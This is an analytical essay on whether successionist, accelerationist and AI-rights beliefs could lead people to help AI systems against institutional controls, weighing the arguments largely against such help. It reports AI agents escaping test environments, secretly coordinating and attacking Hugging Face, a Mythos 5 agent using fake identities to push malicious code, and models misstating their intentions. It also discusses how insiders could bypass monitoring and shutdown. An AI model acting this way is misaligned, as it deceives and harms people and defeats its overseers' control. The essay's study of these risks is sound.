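# Successionist, accelerationist and AI-rights beliefs as motives for helping an AI system against human control

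## What it means to help an AI against the institutions that control it

Companies and governments control the most capable AI systems by deciding who can use them, what they can access, who monitors them and who can switch them off. Most writing on how that control might fail is about the systems themselves, especially misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A smaller part is about people. Successionists believe it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. Accelerationists want AI development to go as fast as possible, and their best-known movement is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. AI-rights advocates seek moral or legal protection for AI systems for the systems' own sake. People can argue for any of these positions in public and pursue them within the law, and holding one is not evidence of disloyalty to an employer or a state.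 It is still unclear whether any of these positions gives its holders a reason to knowingly help an AI against the institutions that control it, and how much that help could change.

### The controls

Institutional controls are the rules, permissions, monitoring, custody of models and power of shutdown that companies and states use to govern an AI system. The rules include company policy and law. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, but it sets no minimum standard for what they do, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* pointed out. Permissions determine which files, accounts and networks a system can reach; a "sandbox" is a test environment that seals a system off from everything else. Monitoring means that people and programs,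 some of them AI models, check what a system does. Custody means keeping a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, where few people can copy them. OpenAI used the power of shutdown in 2026, when an unreleased model ignored instructions and posted its test results on a public website. The company took the model down, improved its safeguards and returned the model to internal use.

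These measures depend on staff who want them to work. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They list four requirements: the ability to set and revise goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and sub-units whose goals match the controller's closely enough. Employees are sub-units in this sense, so a company with good monitoring and a reliable off switch can still lose control of a model if the person reading the alerts would prefer that it escape.

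### Who counts as a willing collaborator

A willing collaborator is a person who knowingly helps an AI system against institutional controls, without being deceived, coerced or merely paid. A committed insider is someone with authorised access whose convictions outweigh loyalty to the institution, and who could therefore become a collaborator of an especially useful kind. Plenty of other people might help an AI past its controls without fitting the definition:

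- A volunteer who maintains a piece of software accepts harmful code because several reviewers vouch for it, and the reviewers are accounts that an AI invented. The volunteer is deceived.
- A technician copies a model's weights for a fee and would do the same for any client. This is bribery. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, adds a mixed case, in which criminal gangs carry out well-paid jobs without knowing that an AI is paying.
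- An administrator restores a model's access because it threatens to publish his private messages.
- A testing team does not notice that its sandbox has a connection to the internet. Anthropic found in August 2026 that it had overlooked a set of its own cybersecurity tests in which the models had internet access, and one of those tests had led to a break-in at an outside organisation. That is carelessness.
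- An engineer switches off a safety filter for a test because the test protocol requires it. The engineer is obeying orders, and the institution has loosened its own control.

Real cases will be less clear. Someone may take money for help he would have given for free, so payment alone does not show that money was his motive. It is harder to distinguish persuasion from deception. Suppose a chatbot convinces a user that it suffers, and the user hides a copy of it. He was deceived if the chatbot invented its evidence, but he is a willing collaborator if he was convinced by arguments that anyone could check, even if those arguments are bad.

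The definition also leaves out people who oppose an institution for other reasons. An insider who steals a model for a foreign government is serving that government, not the AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, was asking for more control over AI when he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* reported. The definition also excludes a campaigner who lobbies a legislature for AI rights, because that person is trying to change the rules through the ordinary political process.

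### What a person can supply

A human helper can offer four main things that an AI system may lack. The first is authorised access, which matters most while the system is still inside a company, where an employee can approve a change or grant a permission that the system could otherwise get only by breaking in. The second is legal standing, which lets the helper own property, sign contracts and go to court. The third is the ability to act physically on machines and buildings. The fourth is defending the system, in public or among colleagues, when others want to shut it down. Public defence is ordinary free speech in nearly every case, and becomes collaboration only when it is part of a knowing attempt to get around a control, for instance by misleading an investigation. Someone whose job is to report what the system does can also help it by staying silent.

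### How the worry began

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, gave an early warning that someone might release a dangerous AI on purpose. He wrote in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that once a recipe for a rogue AI is widely available, it takes only "one or a few genocidal humans" to build one. The motives he listed were anger, hatred, conspiracy theories, religious cults and mental illness. Someone with these motives uses AI as a weapon and has no particular regard for it. The essay also mentions researchers' attraction to building human-like entities with emotions and even consciousness, but treats this as a route to accidents.

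In the FAQ, which followed in June 2023, he gave the worry a rough formula. Let A be the event that within ten years people know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can pay. B is the event that someone then intentionally instructs such an AI to do something catastrophic, C that someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and D that existing defences hold. The risk is then approximately

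P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. The more likely dangerous misalignment is, the less malicious instruction adds to that chance, a consequence Bengio did not dwell on. It therefore matters much less that some people would want a catastrophe if one is already likely without them. If P(C) is 0.9, raising P(B) from zero to 0.5 lifts the middle term only from 0.9 to 0.95. If P(C) is 0.1, the same change lifts it from 0.1 to 0.55.

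About a year later, Bengio raised conviction as a motive. He wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that an AI might have a strong drive to preserve itself because a small minority "who would welcome AI overlords" had given it one, perhaps because they value intelligence over humanity. He also told CNBC that an elite "fringe" in technology wants AI to replace humans, according to Futurism's *Intelligence gives power. So who's going to control that power?* In the two essays he neither named members of this minority nor estimated its size, and his argument does not need it to be large. Successionist writers have since set out their case under their own names. By 2026 attention had also moved from outsiders who know how to build an AI to insiders who have access to one. Transformer wrote that one of the biggest worries about unrestricted internal models is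 what people with privileged access might do with them, and added that on the current path no malicious insider may be necessary.

### Does an AI need people?

One hopeful argument is that an AI system seeking power would fail if enough people refused to help it. It runs on computers that somebody owns and electricity that somebody sells, it has no legal personality, and it cannot act physically unless someone connects it to machinery. It would need things that people control, and would have to get them by deceiving, paying or threatening those people, or by appealing to their convictions.

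The number of people an AI would need to help it depends on the task. To keep power stations and chip factories running against the will of the public, it would need many people for a long time, and broad refusal would defeat it. If a single employee can take a step alone, refusal by ninety-nine out of a hundred employees gives little protection. In the FAQ, Bengio proposes that a committee, and never one person, should make the important decisions about what to ask of a very powerful new AI. In effect, this would make more tasks depend on the cooperation of several people, so that refusals could block them.

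The counterargument is that AI needs people less as it grows more capable. Wholly digital work may need no human help. Where an AI does have to act through people, it can manipulate or hire them, as Bengio noted in 2023, so needing their cooperation does not mean needing willing helpers. Bengio also argued that AI systems able to do physical work through robots would no longer need humans, and that if they were bent on preserving themselves, they would have an incentive to get rid of anyone able to turn them off. Meanwhile, companies are giving AI systems access in the normal course of business. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code, and Transformer reported that internal models increasingly shape and monitor their successors.

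A more capable AI may find human allies more easily, even though it may need them less. The FAQ mentions that people who depend on an AI's services may resist unplugging it, and the more useful a system is, the more people will depend on it.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents, programs that work through long tasks on their own, broke out of OpenAI's test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the events and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The agents were taking a hacking test in which some tasks were impossible by mistake. While looking for a way to cheat, they noticed one another's traces in a shared store of software packages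 and began using the store as a message board. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there. They divided up work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 700 joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main driver as a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

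METR's account mentions no human accomplices. The agents helped one another, a possibility left out of the hopeful argument, which assumes a lone AI surrounded by people. NPR reported that at most six of the agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Other 2026 incidents also appear to have involved no human accomplices. In one, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, an OpenAI model "found and used credentials" to operate a real website, so it did not need an insider to supply a login. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the security think tank IST, stresses that nobody had specifically authorised the actions in the incidents it examined. People did contribute through negligence. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport called it "spectacularly negligent" to run agents with hacking tools for days without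 watching them.

METR's evidence is limited because the researchers looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, lacked a small part of the agents' communications, and had a remit that excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and they were running on OpenAI's computers. Traffic on the message board dropped after many of their runs ended on 12 July. The attack shows that agents can break into another company without human allies, but it doesn't show whether they could have kept themselves running without any.

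The second incident, in which the agent did need a person's approval, occurred during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately disabled the developers' filters against misuse and allowed internet access, so no agent escaped from a sandbox. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project. The project's maintainer had to approve it, so the agent researched the people who ran the project and created fake identities to press for approval.

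A 24-year-old student, Sinan Can Demir, had warned the maintainer. He did not know he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his own conclusion when a second account joined in to defend the first, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. He then ran the code in a sandbox and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. The need for human approval stopped the attack, though AISI attributed the narrow escape to "human vigilance" and not to any technical barrier. Nobody in the episode shared the agent's aims or was asked to. The agent relied on manipulation, using its second account to imitate the public defence that a sincere supporter might have offered.

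*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports later AISI experiments using simulated replays. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A sympathiser who offered such a system real help, relying on its own account of its intentions, could badly misjudge what he was helping.

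### From belief to effect

For a willing collaborator to matter, five things have to happen. A person holds a belief that favours the AI over its controllers; the belief makes the person willing to break a control; the person has access to something the AI needs; the person acts; and the act has an effect. For someone who already holds the belief, the chance of reaching the end is

P(willing) × P(access, if willing) × P(action, if willing with access) × P(effect, if action).

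The conditions matter because the links are not independent. People with strong convictions about AI may be more likely than others to seek work at an AI company, which would make access more common among believers than in the general public. The order can also vary, since an engineer may have access for years before forming the belief.

Each link can fail. Someone may think a future of AI minds would be very good without drawing any conclusion about what to do, or may think it should come about only by consent. A willing person may have nothing to offer beyond an opinion. An employee with both the will and the access may still hold back out of fear of prison, loyalty to colleagues, or doubt about whether this particular system deserves help. An act can also fail because a second person has to approve it or because monitoring catches it in time. Or it may change little because the AI could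 have managed that step by itself, a possibility the Hugging Face attack makes hard to dismiss.

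## The belief that AI should succeed humanity

Successionists seem the most likely people to take an AI's side against its controllers, but they disagree about what kind of AI should succeed humanity and whether people must agree to the succession first. Whether a successionist has any reason to help the systems that companies are building now depends on their answers to these questions.

### From "mind children" to Worthy Successor

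The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its best-known early form. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he foresaw a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) predicted that after about 2050 robots could replace people in every essential task. They would run the companies, do the research and spread into space, while humans stayed on Earth in a nature preserve funded from outside. He already used the phrase "worthy successor" in that essay, but he was making a forecast and did not call for any action.

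At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of speciesism, or prejudice in favour of one's own species, because Musk preferred humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. The writer Scott Alexander discussed Business Insider's account of the quarrel in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). Way of the Future, an attempt to found a religion around the worship of an AI godhead, also began in 2015. Chin and colleagues count it among the more extreme positions.

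Richard Sutton is the most distinguished scientist to defend succession openly. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025 for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he said in a talk that year that part of humanity's role in the universe is to create intelligent machines that will themselves design new things. In *The future of AI*, a lecture at UCLA, Sutton (2026) called AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and urged his audience to embrace it.

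The name "successionism" came from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley who opposes the view. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he defined a successionist as someone who foresees that AI will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes, and accepts it. Most people now use the word more broadly, to include someone who would welcome a peaceful handover in a thousand years. The author David A. Price has called successionists in the technology industry "cheerful apocalyptics", as Landymore reported in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

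Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done the most to organise them. His "worthy successor" is an AI so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future path of life. According to a news story republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he held an early symposium on the idea in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge and told a reporter that the event was about a "posthuman transition", not about AI that serves humanity forever as a tool.

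A second, invitation-only symposium took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Attendees came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. Samuel could name only the keynote speakers. One of them, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

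The guests showed interest by attending, but they disagreed among themselves. Some were transhumanists, who want to improve human beings through technology and keep some version of humanity going. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then to control its own evolution, and expected only a select group of people to make the transition. A researcher at a major AI company said it would be acceptable if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. His remark shows that at least one person inside a leading company holds the strong form of the belief. Samuel did not report what the researcher works on, or that he had considered breaking his employer's rules.

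### Who decides, and who experiences

Successionists may hold either of two views. Control successionism is the view that AI, not humans, should make the decisions that steer the future, whether or not humans survive. Experiential successionism is the view that a world of AI minds with no humans could be at least as good as a human world, because the AIs' experiences could give it value.

In a mild version of control successionism, someone might want AI systems to do much of the work of government because they would be harder to bribe than officials. A legislature could adopt that proposal like any other reform. In the strong version, humans should not make the important judgements at all, perhaps even about their own lives. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) reports that the utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs"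 because they would be more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. Such an AI would not have to be conscious, since a ruler with no feelings could still govern well for the sake of beings that have them.

Experiential successionism depends on consciousness. If AI systems feel nothing, things can't go well or badly for anyone in a world containing only AI systems. The same condition appears in the title of an interview with Martin Rees, the astronomer and former president of the Royal Society, on Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, *If they're conscious, we should step aside*.

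Rees's condition also shows how easily people can move from one view to the other. An AI's consciousness would be a reason to care how it fares, but it would not show that the AI should be in charge, just as children's feelings don't show that they should run the household. A successionist must also argue that the AI would govern better, or that it has a right to govern itself that humans cannot respect while they remain in charge. Moravec's nature preserve also separates how a group fares from whether it is in charge, but with the roles reversed, since the machines take over nearly everything and the humans live on.

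### Value does not depend on biology

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, predicted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that successionist ideologies would present the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable. The case that it is desirable usually runs as follows:

1. What makes a life good is the experience of the one living it, and it does not matter what that being is made of.
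2. AI systems could have experiences as good as human ones or better, and there could be far more of them.
3. The best future is the one with the most wellbeing in total, whoever enjoys it.

Therefore, a world of AIs with no humans would be better than a human world if it contained more wellbeing.

The third premise is total utilitarianism. Critics have long objected to it with the "utility monster", an imaginary being that turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that, under this theory, it should get everyone else's share. A sentient AI could be a real utility monster. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom prefer the term "super-beneficiary", and AI Frontiers describes a compromise in their work that gives such beings 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%.

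That compromise would cost a utilitarian very little. Suppose an AI gets *k* times as much wellbeing from each unit of resources as a human does, and humans keep a fraction *f* of the total. Compared with a world that gives everything to AIs, total wellbeing falls by the proportion

f × (1 − 1/k),

which is always less than *f*. With *f* at 0.01%, keeping humanity costs less than one part in ten thousand, however blissful the AIs are. The first two premises therefore give a utilitarian almost no reason to want humans gone, provided that the AIs will honour the arrangement.

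The commentary in AI Frontiers, which is openly hostile to utilitarianism, replies that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. It argues that some utilitarians would give up guaranteed human survival for a chance of cosmic bliss. This prediction is drawn from a moral theory, and the essay names nobody who has faced the choice. It calls utilitarians' influence in AI companies an "insider threat", but concedes that perhaps none of the people it discusses would endorse human extinction.

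Most people reject the third premise in their own lives. Parents do not think they should give up a child so that a happier stranger can exist, and few people would admire a parent who did. The commentary proposes an alternative called Eigenism, which weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. On this view, people can treat AI systems decently without being obliged to give them the planet.

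Successionists can answer that partiality has limits. A mother may feed her own child first, but she may not starve the neighbour's, and people have used loyalty to their own kind to excuse much cruelty. That history gave Page's accusation its force. Alexander responded by asking whether a Native American was racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. He plainly was not, because wanting one's own group to survive is different from claiming a right to dominate others.

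A successionist can accept that partiality permits humans to refuse to be replaced and still believe the world would be better if they agreed. Someone who held both views would have a reason to try to persuade people, but none to go behind their backs.

### Succession continues cosmic evolution

Other successionists begin with the history of the universe.

1. The universe has passed through stages, from dust and stars to planets and then life, and each stage has produced the next.
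2. Intelligence that is itself designed, and can design more, is the next stage.
3. It is good to help this development along and bad to hold it back.

Therefore humanity should give rise to AI and let it go further than we can.

Sutton set out the stages in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. People can have intelligent children, for example, without knowing what intelligence is. But somebody understands how a designed mind works, he said, so its designers can change it in new ways and at new speeds. Faggella's version, in Samuel's account, compares consciousness to a flame. It may be the rarest thing in the universe, and humanity is the torch that carries it now, but another torch might carry it much further.

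People can see AI as a continuation of life without wanting it to replace humans. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' views on AI risk into chains of reasoning, found four speakers who argued that machines could carry Earth's life and humanity's legacy beyond the planet. Two argued that sending human knowledge and DNA into space would preserve something of humanity if people on Earth died out. Only one described AI as an extension of life's drive against entropy, the tendency toward disorder, and that speaker expected AI and biological life to coexist.

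The third premise is the weak point, because a later stage is not better just for being later. A disease that spread through every living thing would also be a development. Naming a quantity that the universe is supposed to be increasing, such as complexity, does not solve the problem. By one standard mathematical measure of complexity, random noise scores highest. Samuel raises a more fundamental objection to the successionist claim that AI is more valuable than humanity. She asks, "more valuable to whom?" In her view, value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to themselves.

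Faggella has an answer, because the flame he describes is consciousness rather than just progress. If AI systems were conscious, their lives would be valuable to them, so that future would be good for someone. But this answer replaces the cosmic argument with the ethical one. It depends on whether AI systems feel anything and whether possible future minds give living people a reason to make way, and no longer on the stages of the universe. Samuel's question is still a strong objection to that last reason, because a mind loses nothing if it is never created, whereas the people it would replace lose their lives or their future.

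Sutton gave a conditional answer when asked about AI wiping out humanity. According to AI Frontiers, he said it would be acceptable "if it was really true" that humans were holding the universe back, but he did not say how anyone could find that out.

### AIs are our children

1. AI systems come from us. They learn from our writing and skills, and we shape their values.
2. Good parents do not expect to live forever or to control their children's lives, and they are glad when their children surpass them.

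Therefore we should let AI inherit the world, and be proud of it.

Moravec supported the first premise by arguing that humans have two kinds of heredity, one carried by DNA and the other by culture, which passes from mind to mind through language, books and now machines. He held that culture already contains far more information than our genes, and that it could survive without human bodies once robots were fully intelligent. He thought our biological heritage would not be lost, because libraries would at least store it. Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers, and warned against feeling entitled to a good position forever just because we were here first.

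Patel replied that kinship gives little reason to trust a successor with power. He argued that the Nazis were human too, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand it power. He added that parents perhaps should not plan their son's career, but they do try to give him decent values before he becomes powerful. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel did not think so, but suggested that one could still aim for integrity, such as being honest and refusing to take part in harm.

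The analogy also fails to justify replacing humanity, because children do not normally inherit by displacing parents who are still alive and want to stay. Sutton partly accepted this when he said that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. An engineer who secretly frees an AI because he considers it humanity's child would violate that principle by imposing his choice on everyone else.

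Some successionists hope that people themselves can become the successors. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon who copies a patient's brain into a computer one layer at a time, with the patient awake and checking each layer, until the whole mind runs on a machine. Sutton also speaks of succession to AI or to "augmented humans". Alexander doubts that such a merger will happen in time to matter, because people have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, and rewiring an entire brain would be much harder than connecting it to a calculator. Judging by chess, the benefit would probably be brief. For about ten years after a computer beat the world champion, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing.

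### Succession is inevitable

Sutton gave Patel his argument for inevitability in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and there is no consensus on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

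Therefore power will pass to AI or to humans augmented by AI.

Patel accepted all four steps, but they can be questioned. The fourth is less obvious than it looks, since the cleverest people do not rule the world today, because power also depends on law, property and numbers of people. The first step describes only the present, and states have sometimes agreed to restrict a technology without agreeing on much else.

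Even if the conclusion is true, no course of action follows from it alone. Patel compared succession with political change in Russia in the early 1900s. Someone who thought the tsar was governing badly, and that change was coming, would still want to know what kind of change before supporting it. Sutton agrees that the outcome could be good or bad. If so, people have good reason to resist a bad succession, or to delay any succession until they understand it better. Sutton has said elsewhere that "we should not resist succession", but to reach that conclusion he also needs to claim that resistance does harm.

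He argued for that claim in his UCLA lecture, where he compared the politics of AI with the politics of people and said that in both we should avoid centralised control based on fear and seek decentralised cooperation. Governments have indeed often used safety as a pretext for holding on to power. But this is an argument against only that kind of control, and it applies at least as strongly to an AI that gains control of everything as to a regulator.

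Believing that succession is inevitable is also a poor reason to help an AI bring it about. If succession will come whatever people do, a collaborator can at most change when it happens and what form it takes, and he needs another argument to show that those changes are for the better. Sutton himself told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, and that people do better to work towards their own local goals. That advice weighs against acts such as smuggling an AI out of a laboratory to bring about succession.

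### What a successor would have to be like

Alexander says he could accept some AI successors but not others, and he explains the difference with two stories. In the hopeful one, AIs and humans live together for a while, some humans merge with AIs, and the AIs and cyborgs go on to settle the galaxy. They remember humanity fondly and still have art and philosophy, though these would be as obscure to us as James Joyce would be to a caveman. In the bleak one, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It feels nothing, and it studies physics only to build better paperclip machines.

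He draws several conditions for a successor from these stories. It should be conscious, consist of many distinct individuals rather than one enormous mind, and have something like art, science, philosophy and curiosity for their own sake. None of this follows from intelligence alone. Consciousness might accompany only a few kinds of information processing, and training that heavily optimised an AI for a single goal might remove its curiosity and its music.

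Alexander would be uneasy even about an AI that met all these conditions. To explain why, he imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious individuals with hopes of their own. Alexander thinks almost everyone, including Page, would still want humanity to fight. He attributes this to basic rights to life, liberty and property, which the aliens would be violating, so he adds a last condition that the successor should not replace us by force.

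A committed successionist could object that a right is only one consideration, and that enough happiness might outweigh it. But the condition about force also matters as evidence, because a readiness to seize power counts against a candidate's worthiness. Alexander writes that if the aliens want to exterminate us, they are less superior than they think. On this view, an AI that asks for help in getting past its controllers has already given some reason to doubt that it is worthy.

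Faggella's followers do not all share Alexander's list, but Chin and colleagues note that Faggella's own position explicitly opposes tormenting and destroying human beings while remaining open to humanity's replacement. His interview series, The Trajectory, has also included people who want no replacement at all. In another episode, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a worthy successor as a wiser civilisation, with AI as a set of tools for reaching it.

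### Rule by AI or by a few people

A person who isn't a successionist could still side with an AI because they fear what the people controlling it would do with it. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares AI seizing power with a single person or small group using AI to seize it. Tom Davidson, who works at the AI governance think tank Forethought, leans towards thinking that the AI takeover would be less bad, but he offers this as a rough note rather than a confident finding.

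He first argues that today's models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness, while developers reward models for being helpful and kind, and can watch them more closely than any society watches its members. But the relevant comparison is between the AIs and the humans who would seize power, and both are likely to be worse than the average of their kind.

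This selection could reverse the result. In an invented example, moral quality follows a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AIs. Any human or AI that scores below −2 seizes power given the chance. The AIs are better on average but vary more, so more of them score far below −2. The humans who seize power average about −2.4, and the AIs about −3.6.

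Davidson recognises this problem but thinks the simple model exaggerates it. Whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on its willingness to accept correction and respect the law, and only partly on how good its ultimate goals are. A takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI obedient, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to make it kind. A person who takes over the world for himself is likely to be unusually self-absorbed, and people are capable of sadism and revenge. Against his own conclusion, Davidson points out that future models may be trained mostly on automated tasks that reward productivity. An AI driven to be productive might fill the future with things no human would value.

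He does not argue for helping an AI to take over, and calls AI takeover a serious risk. His comparison also leaves out the alternative that most people want, which is that nobody takes over, and AI Frontiers, though it quotes him as a warning sign, concedes that he is not comparing AI with democracies. Anyone who wanted to turn his argument into a reason for collaboration would have to put that alternative back. Let *L* be the value of continued legitimate government, *A* the value of a world after AI takeover and *H* that of a world after human takeover, with *L* the highest and *H* the lowest. If helping an AI raises the chance of AI takeover by *a* and lowers the chance of human takeover by *h*, it does more good than harm only when

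h × (L − H) > a × (L − A).

If *L* is 100, *A* is 20 and *H* is 10, then *h* must be at least about nine-tenths of *a*. The helper must reduce one danger by nearly as much as they increase the other. That could happen if a coup by the AI's owners were already under way. Even then, an insider would usually do better to report the plot, refuse to take part or switch the system off. Switching it off would stop both a coup that relies on the AI and a takeover by the AI.

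### What a successionist has reason to do

Someone who wants a worthy successor has a strong reason to oppose an arbitrary misaligned AI. Such an AI could ruin both humanity's future and the successor's, because once in power it would have no reason to stand aside for something better. Let *q* be the chance that the AI now asking for help is worthy, and *s* the chance that a worthy successor eventually takes over if people keep today's systems under control. If nothing but a worthy successor matters, helping makes sense only when *q* is greater than *s*. If a continuing human future also has value, *q* must exceed *s* by some margin. Alexander says that AIs he would be comfortable with "won't appear by default", which makes *q* low, and testing, monitoring and correcting AI systems raises *s*. Waiting also loses only a small part of a future that could last billions of years. As long as nobody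 can tell a worthy AI from one that only seems worthy, someone with this belief should want laboratories to have good monitoring and a working off switch.

The argument weakens if he becomes convinced that people will never hand over power, however good the candidate. Then *s* is close to zero, and even a small *q* may look worth the gamble. AI Frontiers describes a case in which the public votes to keep humans in charge permanently. Some utilitarians regard the vote as a disastrous "lock-in" and are tempted to release an AI whose values they share. A successionist who insists on consent would still refuse to help the AI, but one who cares only about the result might help it, unless he also put enough value on the human future he would be risking.

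The two kinds of successionists differ in their attitudes to controls on AI. A purely experiential successionist wants happy AI minds to exist, and humans can create those while remaining in charge. He may object to a law that bans them, but he does not generally object to monitoring or shutdown, except where he thinks they harm a mind that already exists. A strong control successionist thinks humans are the wrong people to supervise AI. He wants institutional controls to end, although he may want this to happen by agreement, and only once there is an AI fit to take over.

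Successionists can also get what they want without breaking any rules. Critch's main fear is a gradual process in which companies automate one industry after another until the economy no longer needs people, and a minority of humans go along with it. The AI systems may fully obey their owners, who do not much care whether humanity survives. In that case, no control fails and nobody is a willing collaborator in the sense used here.

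Two versions of the belief lack the restraint that the idea of a worthy successor provides. In one, what matters is that intelligence grows, as some accelerationists hold. On that view, even a deceptive or unfeeling AI would qualify as a successor if it were intelligent enough, and its misalignment would be no objection. Page's reported remarks about digital life are too brief to show whether he would go that far. Sutton's conditions about good outcomes and voluntary change suggest that he would not.

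In the other version, the believer still holds that an AI must be worthy to succeed humanity, but thinks a present AI already is. A person could reach this view without any unusual philosophy. Davidson, who fears AI takeover, describes today's systems as "really nice and ethical", and someone who worked with one every day might come to think it wiser than the executives who control it. If the believer is wrong, he is wrong about the facts. AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 attack showed that pleasant and thoughtful conversation is weak evidence of how a system behaves when it has something to gain. The believer would already agree with general arguments about unworthy AIs, but records of what that particular system did when it thought nobody was watching might change his mind.

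## Accelerationism and its attitude to controls on AI

Most accelerationists see controls on AI as an obstacle, but they disagree about which ones. Some object to laws that limit companies, some to companies keeping their models secret, and a few to any human restraint on machine intelligence. Someone who objects only to the laws may want companies to keep strict control of their own systems. Only an objection to all human restraint gives a person much reason to help an AI against its operator, the company or agency that runs it.

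### Where e/acc came from

The British philosopher Nick Land developed a bleak form of accelerationism in the 1990s. According to Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), which summarises an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, Land saw capitalism as a process that would end in artificial superintelligence and human extinction, and he supported that process. Left-wing accelerationists such as Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wanted to speed up technology for egalitarian ends, including a universal basic income.

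Effective accelerationism came much later, in May 2022, when a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it as a product of the site's "schizosphere", as Nadia Asparouhova recounted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who co-founded the computing company Extropic. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with people's money and time and counts the dangers of AI among its priorities. In a 2023 conversation with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Verdon recalled that the founders had bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and people who "seek to control our lives". Their first complaint about control was therefore about people restricting other people.

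### The thermodynamic argument

Verdon and a co-founder known as bayeslord set out their reasoning in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They begin with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how matter in a flow of energy can rearrange itself to absorb and disperse more of that energy. A plant, for example, catches sunlight, uses it to grow and gives off heat. They infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy.

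The word "exponentially" comes from a result in statistical physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In simple form, it compares the chance of a process with the chance of the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^σ,

where σ is the entropy that the process produces, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant. If σ is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards.

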